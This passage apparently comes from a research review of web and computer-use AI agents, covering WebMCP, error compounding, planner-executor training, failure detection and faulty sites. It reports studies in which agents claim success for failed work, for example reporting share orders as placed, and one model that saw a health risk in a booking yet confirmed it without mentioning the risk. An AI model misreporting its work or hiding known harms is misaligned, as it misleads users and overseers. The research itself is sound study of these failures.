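Dominic Farolino, who works on WebMCP at Google, responded to such criticism in August by saying that many operations, such as filtering a list or adding a layer in a picture editor, don't look like forms. Farolino also pointed out that Apple's own assistant, Siri, controls Mac apps through a very similar system of functions, even though those apps have a reputation for accessibility. By then, sites in the Chrome trial had registered functions in code about 172 million times and through forms only about 20,000 times. These figures show which version developers prefer, but a page can register a function that no agent ever calls. The reports that WebMCP is several times cheaper and faster than operating the page come from people who promote it or sell related services.

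### Who would write the functions, and for which sites?

Even a good function can break when a website changes. The Google Maps function that Jiang and colleagues wrote finds the travel time by looking for "Fk3sm", a label in the page's code. If Google renames the label, the function will stop working for every agent that uses it, although a single repair would fix it for all of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sites give important elements names that they promise not to change. This would be a new obligation for site owners, who can currently redesign their pages whenever they like.

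Developers who write functions for their own site can update them along with the page, but they then have two interfaces to test. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that complex sites will probably need restructuring or extra code. WebMCP is also still changing. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists three commands that WebMCP's designers removed or replaced within months, so some early adopters have already had to rewrite their work.

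Site owners may also have reasons to refuse to provide functions for agents. A site funded by advertising earns nothing from an agent that never looks at the adverts, and a company that makes cancelling a subscription difficult won't want to publish a "cancel" function. Jiang and colleagues respond that outsiders can write functions for a site without waiting for its owner, much as they write browser extensions today, and that a function can pause to show the user a notice or ask for consent. An owner who doesn't want agents could still break an outsider's function by changing the page. Shopify has a clearer reason to cooperate, because an agent that reaches the checkout may bring a sale.

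Search Engine Journal notes that Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, has shown that it can add WebMCP to a site without changing the site's own code. This could provide functions for sites whose owners would never write them, but it would also give another company a say in what agents can do there.

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compares four ways for agents to use online shops and describes a trade-off between ordinary pages, which work almost everywhere, and the shops' own functions, which allow precise operations but vary from shop to shop. An agent comparing headphones at five shops might find five search functions with different inputs, and it would have to work out what "price" means in each one.

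Jiang and colleagues accept that functions won't cover the whole web at first, but they expect a fairly small set, such as search, checkout and account changes, to cover much of what people ask for. That seems plausible for large shops and travel sites, but much less likely for a local clinic or a small hotel whose booking page nobody has updated in years. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that sites publish a file that specifies which interface agents should use, and it too keeps the ordinary page as a fallback for sites without a better interface.

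Browser support is also incomplete. In early November, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* listed trials in Chrome and Edge and support in ChatGPT's desktop app, while Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had not settled its position. An agent may still need to click on a site that offers functions. ChatGPT doesn't yet support functions that come only from embedded content, so if a hotel's calendar sits in a frame from another company, the agent has to operate it by clicking. Han found that clicks could disappear in this kind of frame.

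## Does improving basic actions improve whole tasks?

If errors compound as in the formula $p^n$, an agent that gets better at single actions should complete many more whole tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training a small model on single actions. The model became much better at them, but it completed no more whole tasks than before until the researchers added a planner that broke each task into steps.

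### A verdict for every interaction

The experiment used MiniWeb, the researchers' set of 65 imitation websites. The sites include a shop, a bank, a map service and a mail program, all set in one fictional city, and a purchase on one site can produce a receipt on another. Every attempt starts from the same stored data, and the sites log each request the agent's browser sends.

Six annotators wrote the 369 tasks and marked the basic interactions, or primitives, that each task requires. The 37 primitives fall into seven families. The table shows how often ten small agents got them right.

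| Family | Example | Average | Worst and best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Following a link or menu | 63% | 54%, 79% |
| Text entry | Searching, sending a message | 50% | 39%, 63% |
| Reasoning | Counting items and reporting the number | 47% | 26%, 64% |
| Forms | Booking, paying, logging in | 43% | 27%, 62% |
| Discrete selection | Choosing from a dropdown, sorting a list | 41% | 25%, 60% |
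| Files and clipboard | Uploading or exporting a file | 38% | 20%, 61% |
| Dragging and drawing | Setting a price slider, signing by hand | 12% | 0%, 24% |

In one task, the agent has to search the map site for "coffee", set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open the page of a café called Cedar Cup Coffee. Fara1.5-4B, a small model trained for web use, opened the right café but left the rating filter at "Any". A test that checked only the last page would have passed it. MiniWeb marks the filter step as failed, and therefore the whole task. This scoring is strict, since a user who only wanted the café's page would have been satisfied, but it shows the developer which interaction to work on.

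For these results, a language model judged the attempts using the request log and screenshots. A person who checked 120 attempts reached the same verdict on about 92% of whole-task outcomes, roughly as often as two people agreed with each other.

### Where ten small agents fail

All ten agents use models with 4 to 9 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The best agent completed 54.7% of the tasks and the worst 25.5%.

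Dragging and drawing was the weakest family of interactions for every agent. Together, the agents got 21 of 170 right (12.4%). In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area but went wrong during the gesture or just after it, much like the ComponentBench agent that kept nudging a load meter.

The six agents trained specifically for web or computer use did worse at this than the four general models, averaging 9% against 18%, though one of the six has no drag action. Pham-Dinh and colleagues suspect that training on whole tasks gives agents too little practice with rare interactions. When they labelled the tasks of four older benchmarks, only 0.3% of the labels involved anything like dragging. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the ten agents were trained, and its account fits this explanation. The drag action appeared only in recordings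 of people, while most of the training data came from software agents that never used it. The paper reports that the finished models struggle to drag.

Even so, dragging has little effect on the overall score. MiniWeb's tasks require dragging only 17 times, so an agent that dragged perfectly would complete at most 17 more of the 369 tasks. They require discrete selection about ten times as often.

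Of all the families, discrete selection also best predicted overall success. Ranking the agents by how well they select gives almost the same order as ranking them by how many whole tasks they complete, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.95 for reasoning and 0.83 for forms, but only 0.21 for text entry. For example, Fara-7B got more text entries right than Qwen3.5-4B (54% versus 39%) but completed fewer tasks (29% versus 40%).

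With only ten agents, these correlations are rough. The 0.21 could easily have come from a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. A task passes only if each of its interactions passes, so success on any common family of interactions will tend to correlate with whole-task success. Text entry is common too, so this can't fully explain the correlations. A generally better model will probably be better at both dropdowns and whole tasks, in which case training a weak model on dropdowns might not raise its overall score.

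### One task worked through

These ten agents' average success rate on tasks with $n$ primitives is within 3.8 percentage points of $p^n$, where $p$ is 62%, their success rate on tasks with a single primitive.

The café request has three parts: the search, the filter and the page to open. For an average task of that length, the formula gives

$$0.62^3 \approx 0.24,$$

so the measured rate must lie between about 20% and 28%. If the agents never made a mistake with the filter and stayed the same at everything else, the formula would give 0.62², or 38%. If they reached 80% on all three parts, it would give 51%.

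The fit describes agents as they are, so it can't show whether practice on basic actions would produce this gain. Training that raises $p$ may also change other things about the agent.

### Practice alone

To find out, Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, which had completed about 40% of all the tasks. They set 13 of the 65 sites aside for testing and generated practice material on the other 52.

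For each exercise, software picked a control and a value, such as a price slider and $50. A stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the instruction and a short script to carry it out with mouse and keyboard. The researchers kept a recording only if the site showed the requested result at the end but not at the start. This produced 3,128 recordings at about four cents each. They also made 857 longer examples by joining pairs of recordings, and 629 examples in which the agent makes a mistake and corrects it.

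After the practice, success on new sites rose from 55.3% to 80.3% across 103 tasks that each needed one interaction, with gains in all six families that the researchers trained. At these rates, $p^n$ predicts that success on a task with three primitives would rise from 17% to 52%.

Success on the 62 whole tasks from the test sites was essentially unchanged, at 38.7% before and 39.2% after. Within those tasks, the agent got 44.1% of the primitives right before and 45.1% after. It did worse on outside benchmarks, falling from 27.1% to 20.3% on WebArena-Lite, from 45.5% to 32.8% on WebVoyager and from 17.9% to 8.6% on Online-Mind2Web.

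The agent had learned to stop too soon. Almost all its practice ended after one or two interactions, so it tended to end whole tasks at that point too. The median length of its attempts fell from 18 steps to 9 on MiniWeb, and from 100 to 14 on Online-Mind2Web. Such an agent might respond to the café request by searching for coffee and reporting that it had finished.

Stopping early was only part of the problem. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same recordings without the final step, in which the agent declares that it is done. This copy used its full budget of 40 steps in 96% of attempts and completed 34.4% of the MiniWeb tasks. It may have answered questions badly because it had never practised finishing, but it did no better on tasks that needed no answer.

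The practice instructions also specified the interaction, as in "set the maximum price to $50". For a real request, the agent often has to work out which interactions it needs and in what order, and it had not practised this.

Studies of language models on non-web tasks have found a similar gap. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that practised single operations, for example on a list of numbers, often got better at those operations but did not reliably improve at tasks that combined them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that models first needed a sufficient grasp of the single skills, but more practice on those skills alone did not necessarily help with combined tasks.

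### Adding a planner

Pham-Dinh and colleagues then split the work between two copies of the model. The planner, an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-4B, looks at the page and chooses the next step, but it can't click or type. It sends one short instruction to the executor, the copy that operates the page. The executor receives only that instruction, has at most 15 actions to carry it out, and reports back. The harness also reports to the planner whether the page's address or title has changed, and the planner chooses another step or finishes.

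For the café, the planner's instructions might be to search for "coffee", then set a minimum rating of 4.0, then open the café's page. Each instruction is much like one from the practice recordings, and stopping after a single interaction is now correct.

The next table compares the main versions, all of which use Qwen3.5-4B. The "MiniWeb tasks" column covers the 62 whole tasks on MiniWeb's test sites.

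| Agent | Single interactions | MiniWeb tasks | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 55.3% | 38.7% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 17.9% |
| Alone, trained on single interactions | 80.3% | 39.2% | 20.3% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| Planner, untrained executor | 54.0% | 45.2% | 30.7% | 59.9% | 21.8% |
| Planner, executor trained on whole tasks | – | 47.8% | 34.2% | 62.1% | 23.2% |
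| Planner, executor trained on single interactions | 71.5% | 58.1% | 36.4% | 65.5% | 33.9% |

With both the planner and the practice, the agent completed 36 of the 62 MiniWeb tasks on average, compared with 24 for the untrained model alone. The planner with an untrained executor completed 28. Most of the gain therefore came from the practice, but only in the version with a planner. The four extra tasks from planning alone could be due to chance, but the further eight from training the executor probably are not.

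Whether planning or execution contributes more depends on the benchmark. On WebVoyager, where many tasks are long searches for information, planning alone added 14 of the 20 points gained. On Online-Mind2Web, the trained executor added 12 of the 16 points. The researchers left out blocked and outdated tasks from both live benchmarks, so these scores are not comparable with published ones.

The formula is also more accurate with the planner. With a 71.5% success rate on single interactions, $p^n$ predicts 37% for tasks with three primitives, and the agent completed 33.3% of the tasks with three or more. The untrained model alone completed 14.5% of these, against a prediction of 17%. The close agreement is partly luck, since the single interactions came from generated tasks and the longer tasks came from people. But the formula fails for the trained model working alone, which it predicted would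 score highest.

Using a planner has drawbacks. It lowered success on single interactions from 80.3% to 71.5%, presumably because a single interaction needs no plan and the planner added another step that could fail. The complete agent called the model 36 times per MiniWeb task, compared with 21 for the untrained model alone. On WebArena-Lite, the planner ran out of turns in 40% of attempts.

### Would any extra training have helped?

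The executor might have improved only because its training covered more websites. To check, Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained another executor on whole tasks from the same 52 sites, using almost the same number of steps, about 27,600. With the planner, it completed 47.8% of the MiniWeb tasks, not clearly better than the untrained executor's 45.2%.

Practice on single interactions beat this by about ten points on both MiniWeb and Online-Mind2Web. The difference on Online-Mind2Web is well supported, but the one on MiniWeb becomes uncertain after correcting for the number of comparisons. The differences on the other two benchmarks are small enough to be due to chance.

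The two sets of recordings also differed in quality. For single interactions, Gemini wrote the scripts with access to the page's code, and the site's own records confirmed each result. For whole tasks, the small model made the attempts, and Gemini judged them from screenshots and logs. In a test on other tasks, about 22% of the attempts Gemini accepted had failed. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better demonstrations.

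The planner also suits one executor more than the other. It gives short instructions like those the first executor was trained on, whereas the second was trained on whole tasks and is never given one. The researchers don't report how a model trained on those whole tasks performs without a planner. The nearest comparison is Fara1.5-4B, a web agent of the same size, which completed 48.4% of the 62 tasks in its own harness. That result comes from a single run and is six tasks fewer than the best version with a planner.

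The results support the fairly modest claim that practice on basic interactions can raise whole-task success when something else, not necessarily a separate planner, combines those interactions. Gupta and colleagues trained their models on a mixture of whole tasks and single skills, with about 7% single skills. The idea is sensible, but they didn't test the mixture without the single skills, so it's unclear how much those contributed.

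Even this practice included hardly any of the interaction that agents found hardest. In 73 of the 74 slider recordings, the script set the value by clicking on the slider's track instead of dragging the handle. The model did practise dragging to draw signatures and move items, but Pham-Dinh and colleagues say they have not solved dragging.

### When better clicking is enough

Other studies keep the planner fixed and change only the model that does the clicking. In *MMBench-GUI* (2025), whole-task success rose roughly in line with clicking accuracy, while using a stronger planner with about the same clicking accuracy added only 3.6 points. *BiGrounder* (2026) tested several clicking models with GPT-4o as the planner. The model it introduces, which does well on grounding tests, had the highest success rate on both sets of whole tasks.

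These agents already had a way to combine actions, so better clicking could directly help them complete more tasks. Many general models in 2025 were also so bad at finding elements that almost any improvement would have helped. Among agents that already click accurately, other differences can matter more. *PACT* (2026) compares ways of training an agent for Android phones. Two versions tied on clicking accuracy, but one completed 69.0% of whole tasks and the other 61.2%. The better one hit the right spot 96% of the time on a grounding test, so its aim had little room to improve.

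*Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (Guo, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that phone agents had much the same trouble as the trained model on MiniWeb. UI-TARS-7B completed 11% of a set of combined tasks, such as finding information in one app and using it in another. When a person split the same tasks into separate instructions, it completed 60%. The person also carried information from one step to the next, so the improvement isn't due to shorter instructions alone. Guo and colleagues then built a scheduler to split tasks and carry information between steps. On a larger set of 50 tasks, the scheduler raised the agent's success from 6% to 46%, but it ran on GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one it directed. The MiniWeb result is more convincing because the planner there was no stronger than the executor.

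Another phone agent, OS-Atlas, scores well on grounding tests but completed only 6% of the tasks, even after a person had split them into steps. It often failed to detect that it had finished a step and should return control to the planner, a problem that better planning can't fix.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models, which Pham-Dinh and colleagues did not test because of the cost. They trained only one model, at one size and with one amount of data. A frontier model may already break a request into steps well enough that a separate planner adds little. The phone results are slight evidence of this. M3A, an agent running on GPT-4o, completed 57% of the combined tasks unaided and 80% when a person split them. That gap is much smaller than the one for UI-TARS-7B, but still large for a leading model of 2024.

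## Do agents notice when an action has failed?

An agent can choose the right next step only if it knows whether the last one worked. If a hotel booking fails and the agent notices the error message, it can try again or tell the user. Otherwise, it may go on to cancel the user's other reservation, leaving the user to discover on arrival that they have no room.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure like this on an imitation of the share-trading app Robinhood. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell its worst-performing holding and spend the proceeds on its best-performing one. The researchers had altered the site so that it eventually accepted orders as "pending" but never carried them out. The agent assumed the sale had gone through, ordered 79 shares with the proceeds, and reported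 that it had placed both orders successfully.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 user complaints, about 10% of its total, about agents misreporting what they had done. Complaints can't show how often this happens, but *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives some idea. Its agents reported a step as complete, with no shortcomings, in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed, so a report of completion was only weak evidence that the work was right.

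### What an agent can check

An agent that has changed the dates of a hotel reservation and pressed Save can't reliably tell whether the save worked by checking whether the page changed. The page can change just because a banner has loaded. The change can also occur in a part of the page the harness doesn't check. Han's agent, for example, clicked successfully inside a frame, but the harness reported that nothing had happened.

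The agent could check the dates by reading them back from the form, but the site may have stored different ones. The ComponentBench agents that chose the right value but never pressed Apply could have passed this check.

A confirmation message may disappear before the agent next looks at the page. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) tested the same controls in nine different implementations. Agents succeeded in only 10 of 27 attempts at tasks with brief pop-up messages, and Gao recommends that sites keep the outcome visible on the page.

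A site's message can also be wrong. In some of Yin and colleagues' tests, the site responded as though it had saved a change, sometimes with a green "Saved" banner, but saved nothing. Six agents that worked from page text failed 70% of these runs, ranging from 62% to 94% depending on the model. A real site can mislead an agent this way if it shows the message before its server finishes saving.

The best way for an agent to check a reservation is to reopen it and read what the site stored. But the site may return an outdated copy, and the agent can only compare the record with its own understanding of the request. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to change uppercase text in a document to lowercase. It converted only the passages written entirely in capitals, although the correct answer had every letter in lowercase.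 It then read the saved file and confirmed the change.

Agents often stop without properly checking that the task is done. Yin and colleagues classified the failures of the six text-based agents on altered sites and found that in 75% of them, the agent declared itself finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. The agents' instructions told them to verify the task before finishing, but this was not enough. These shares would be lower on ordinary sites, because the researchers had altered the pages to make failure more likely.

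### What the site recorded and what the agent declared

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) is a test that records both what happened and whether the agent declared itself finished. It has 152 tasks on six imitation Russian websites, including a shop, a hotel search and a rail ticket office. When an agent adds something to the basket, the page logs a "basket_add" event with the item and quantity. If the agent clicks Add but the site doesn't register it, no such event appears.

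Each task has a list of required events, 3.4 on average. Buying a train ticket requires seven, covering the two cities, the date, the train, the fare, the basket and the payment. An agent that chooses the wrong fare completes six of the seven events and fails the task. A program compares the log with the list, so no language model has to judge a screenshot.

The next table shows results for three models, as shares of all 152 tasks. Fara1.5-9B is a small model that works from screenshots. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

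| Model | Harness | Declared finished | Succeeded, by the log | Declared finished but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Browser Use | 99.3% | 70.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Ouroboros, fresh memory | 86.8% | 79.6% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Browser Use | 99.3% | 71.1% | 28.2% |
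| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 0.7% |
| Fara1.5-9B | Fara | 57.2% | 63.8% | 7.9% |

With OpenManus, GPT-5.6 Luna reported every task as finished, so its reports did not show which tasks had succeeded. With Ouroboros, the same model completed more tasks and made far fewer false reports. A developer who judged success by the agent's own reports would have chosen OpenManus, the worst harness for this model.

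Some agents made the opposite mistake and completed tasks without declaring that they had finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 18 of the 87 tasks it completed with OpenHands, and Fara1.5-9B did it in about 14% of all tasks. If the software running the agent then restarted the task, the agent could order the same groceries twice.

OpenHands made few false declarations, but this doesn't prove that its agents checked their work better. Runs that end in a harness error count as unfinished, and many of its runs ended without a declaration, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. The benchmark also counts only the action that ends a run, not the agent's final message, where some agents may have admitted a problem. Each combination had only one run, but a difference as large as 3.3% versus 40.8% is unlikely to be chance.

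The conditions specify only what has to happen, so an agent that bought the right train ticket but also left an unwanted book in the basket could still pass.

### Failing without leaving a mess

Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, checked for unwanted changes too. Their 28 tasks use Windows programs, many of them for dental practices, clinics and accounts departments, where a wrong entry can do lasting damage. The agents see screenshots and operate the programs by mouse and keyboard. Each run starts on a fresh copy of Windows, and programs compare the relevant files and database records before and after. There are four possible outcomes:

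| | Result or remaining state is acceptable | Something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | Valid success | Invalid success |
| Agent fails, stops or runs out of time | Valid failure | Invalid failure |

The researchers call a run atomic if it ends in a valid success or a valid failure. "Atomic" here means all-or-nothing, as it does in databases, so even a booking that takes 50 clicks is atomic if it ends with either the right room booked or no unwanted changes.

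In one invalid success, an agent had to add a patient to a dental practice's records. It reported success and returned a plausible record, but it had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. If it had given up before saving, someone could have run the task again. Now somebody has to find the wrong number, perhaps after an insurer has rejected a claim.

The researchers tested six models with two kinds of step-by-step instructions. Experts wrote the first kind, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second from a screen recording of an expert doing the task. Each cell shows valid successes, then valid failures, then the two kinds of invalid outcome combined.

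| Model | Expert's instructions | Instructions from a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% / 10.7% / 10.7% | 50.0% / 39.3% / 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% / 7.1% / 17.9% | 53.6% / 28.6% / 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% / 14.3% / 14.3% | 46.4% / 39.3% / 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% / 21.4% / 35.7% | 25.0% / 39.3% / 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% / 85.7% / 7.1% | 10.7% / 89.3% / 0.0% |
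| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% / 96.4% / 0.0% | 3.6% / 96.4% / 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 was perfectly atomic but completed only one of 28 tasks. Atomicity, like the reliability measure in OpenApps, means little without a success rate. The model passed 83.8% of ComponentBench's tasks from screenshots, so a poor match with this harness may explain many of its failures.

The instructions written from recordings lowered the Claude models' rate of valid success by 21 to 29 points. Their rate of invalid outcomes stayed the same, so the additional failures were safe.

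Across both sets of instructions, 46 runs ended with something wrong, and in 38 of them the agent reported success. In some of these 38, the agent only had to look something up and gave the wrong answer, so it did no lasting damage. With one run per task, small differences between models mean little. The programs can also detect only the changes they monitor.

### Fewer harmful mistakes in office work

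Newer models make far fewer harmful mistakes on some tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) repeated a test of 690 office tasks involving email, a calendar, customer records, website statistics and a project board. In 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks and took an unintended harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and took an unintended harmful action in 1.9%.

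These agents call 26 functions, such as one that searches the calendar, instead of operating web pages, so they never have to drag a slider or keep a menu open. The results show how well an agent can do when the software carries out its actions dependably, but they provide little evidence about how well agents click.

Part of the improvement comes from changes to the test. Many of GPT-4's original failures came from function calls in the wrong format, which the new harness prevents. Styles and Miller also corrected faulty questions and answers, and when they reran GPT-4, those corrections alone raised its score from 49% to 57%. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

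Styles and Miller's figures show that when the strongest agents fail, they usually take a harmful action. Claude Fable 5 did so in about 13 of its roughly 16 failed tasks, compared with fewer than half of GPT-4's failures. Harmful actions have become rare because agents fail less often. These figures contradict Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

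The remaining mistakes are often simple. In one task, the agent was told to book a meeting if a colleague had overdue tasks. It booked the meeting even though the colleague had tasks due that day but none overdue. Claude Opus 4.8 compared a percentage growth figure with a raw number of another kind. Agents also sometimes forget that a search returns at most five results and treat the first five calendar events as the full list. All these function calls worked as intended, so checking that each action had succeeded would not catch the mistakes.

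### Checking after each action

A harness can return evidence with each action, without a separate request from the model. Yu and colleagues at Huawei built one for desktop programs. After a click or keystroke, the harness reports whether it delivered the input to the right window and attaches a new picture of that window. The model then judges whether the action had the intended effect. It can also inspect a saved file directly.

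This harness completed 93.5% of the work in OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 desktop tasks, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent on the same model, Claude Opus 5. The checks after each action account for little of this gap. When the researchers removed them on 49 tasks, the agent failed two more tasks, and neither failure came from a missing check. The agent could still request a screenshot, and it did so far more often. On the image-editing tasks, its requests rose from 61 to 195 and its estimated cost rose by 57%. Automatic screenshots therefore made checking cheaper but had no clear effect on the score.

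Another part of the harness counts edits since the last save and reminds the model to save its work. The agent scored 5.5 to 6.6 points lower on tasks involving several programs when it ran without this and several other reminders and with a different number of past screenshots. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the save reminder.

Developers can also train a model to check whether its actions worked. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained two small models for phone apps to predict the effect of each action and compare the next screen with the prediction. During training, the penalty for seeing a success that hadn't happened was four times the penalty for missing a real one. When the researchers showed the models an unchanged screen and a history that recorded an action as taken, the models chose a correct recovery action 51% and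 53% of the time. UI-TARS-7B, the best rival with a reported figure, did so 45.5% of the time.

An agent that repaired half its errors would do much better on long tasks, but this training covers only failures that leave the screen unchanged. It wouldn't teach a model to notice, for example, that it had saved the wrong insurance number.

Website designers can also help. In one of Gao's experiments, correcting the labels and roles of faulty controls raised agents' success rate from 43% to 67%, and making the available choices and current state explicit raised it to 90%. Error messages that explained how to fix the problem also helped agents recover.

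### Asking a person first

A check after an action comes too late if the agent can't undo it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking the user to confirm a step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. It also recommends reversible alternatives, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

Each confirmation takes the user's time, and confirmations become ineffective when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that had access to people's files. In 80 of them, the agent acted under automatic approval. Some users had turned off confirmations because they would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, the confirmation showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A web agent that asks "Click Confirm?" tells the user just as little.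 When the agent is booking a hotel, a confirmation that gives the hotel, dates, price and refund policy lets the user catch a mistake.

An agent can't always come up with that question itself, because it may leave out something it has noticed. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to make ordinary bookings that would harm someone. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for a client. According to her record, the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but the session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C.

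The agents completed harmful bookings in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, excluding specialised computer-use models and the most cautious proprietary ones. One DeepSeek model described the conflict in its reasoning in more than 80% of its harmful runs, but still confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the conflict. The Claude and GPT models completed at most 3.6% of the harmful bookings, though some also left many harmless ones unfinished.

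A user who saw only the DeepSeek agent's summary would have had no reason to object. The harness could instead take the confirmation details directly from the pages, including the client's record, but it would need a way to identify the record as relevant.

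## What happens when pages are slow, altered or hostile?

Most of the tests described so far use websites that load properly, keep the same layout and contain nothing meant to mislead the agent. Real websites can have accidental faults, such as a hotel search that times out. They also change for legitimate reasons, such as when a hotel redesigns its calendar or adds a pop-up about breakfast. Some are manipulative, like a booking page that quietly adds travel insurance. Reloading the page often gets past a fault, and an agent can work out a new layout. Manipulation is harder to handle because its designer can change it when it stops working.

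### Slow pages and server errors

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tests agents on faulty websites by passing all the browser's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the site. The proxy decrypts each page, can delay it or replace it with an error message, and encrypts it again before passing it on. The agent and the site don't need to change, so *WAREX* can add faults to existing benchmarks. An earlier tool, *WABER*, used the same approach on two WebArena agents and also measured their speed and cost.

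Kara and colleagues ran GPT-4o with a different harness on each of three tests: 660 tasks from WebArena, 643 from WebVoyager, and all 112 from REAL, which uses copies of popular sites. The proxy simulated network errors by waiting ten seconds and then showing an error page, and server errors by returning code 500, which means something has gone wrong on the site's side. A person would usually reload the page in either case. The researchers also repeated the runs with an instruction in the prompt to reload the page.

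| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, agent told to reload | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, agent told to reload | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

Network errors hurt performance the most on all three tests. On WebArena, the agent's average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because it tended to declare the task impossible as soon as it saw the error. The WebVoyager agent handled server errors better because its harness sends it to Google when a page fails, and it could continue from there. This didn't help when the connection itself seemed to be down.

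When told to reload, the WebVoyager agent regained almost all the performance it had lost, so it must already have been able to reload. The size of this gain is a little uncertain because the paper's text gives a much smaller figure for server errors than its table does. On REAL, the instruction made no clear difference, since the 4.5% and 3.6% in the table correspond to only five and four tasks.

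The third fault was a ten-second delay to a page's scripts, which can leave buttons unresponsive and images missing. It didn't lower scores on WebVoyager's live sites, which load many scripts, but it did on the other two tests, where each script matters more. GPT-OSS, a small model, received no screenshots, so it had less chance of detecting that a page looked broken. It reloaded the page only 15 times across the REAL tasks, compared with 46 times for GPT-4o.

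GPT-4o failed most of these tasks even when the sites worked, so newer agents may well handle faults better. Training can also help. In the journal version of the paper, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on recordings of agents that ran into a fault and recovered, which raised its rate of recovering from errors by 88.9%. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%.

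### New layouts, pop-ups and unfamiliar rules

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered websites in six controlled ways and measured how much each change hurt agents' performance. They built ten sites, including a shop, a calendar and an online file store, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models attempted every task on the unaltered sites and on each altered version. A program checked several things during each task, such as whether the agent had reached the right page or filled in a field correctly. The scores below are the average share of these checks that the agents passed.

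| Version of the sites | Stage it disturbs | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 54% |
| Page code contains decoys and hidden elements | Reading the page | 50% |
| Text changes size, elements rotate and move | Reading the page | 46% |
| 35% of clicks and text entries fail at random | Carrying out the action | 46% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | Carrying out the action | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | Choosing the action | 31% |
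| Some buttons need a double click, and the page doesn't say so | Choosing the action | 26% |

The random failures did surprisingly little harm. People needed seven steps for a typical task. With a 35% failure rate, an agent that never retried would complete seven steps only about 5% of the time (0.65⁷), so the agents evidently retried a lot. People also retried, and their average rose to 10.3 steps, close to the 10.8 expected if they repeated each failed action until it worked.

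When a button needs a double click, repeating a single click doesn't help, because each one just selects the button again. On these versions of the sites, about 96% of runs included the same action at least twice in a row, up from 58% on the unaltered sites, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. A notice on the page raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 29% to 39%, but GLM-4.6V scored about 21% with or without it. The agents also reported their own results unreliably, in the worst case claiming 5.3 times as many successes as they had.

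Few online shops require a double-click, though some file storage sites do, so these two versions show how badly agents handle an unfamiliar rule rather than how much their scores would drop on a typical site. The agents' score on the unaltered sites is also suspiciously low. People passed every checkpoint in seven steps, while the agents took 62 steps on average and passed about half. The older o4-mini beat GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these failures may come from the harness, which was the same for every model.

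Changes that a person would hardly notice can also affect how agents perform. *OpenApps* reports more than 10,000 runs by seven agents on six small apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map. The agents had 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, made one change at a time across all the apps: a dark theme, an ornate font, German text, or long or misleading descriptions.

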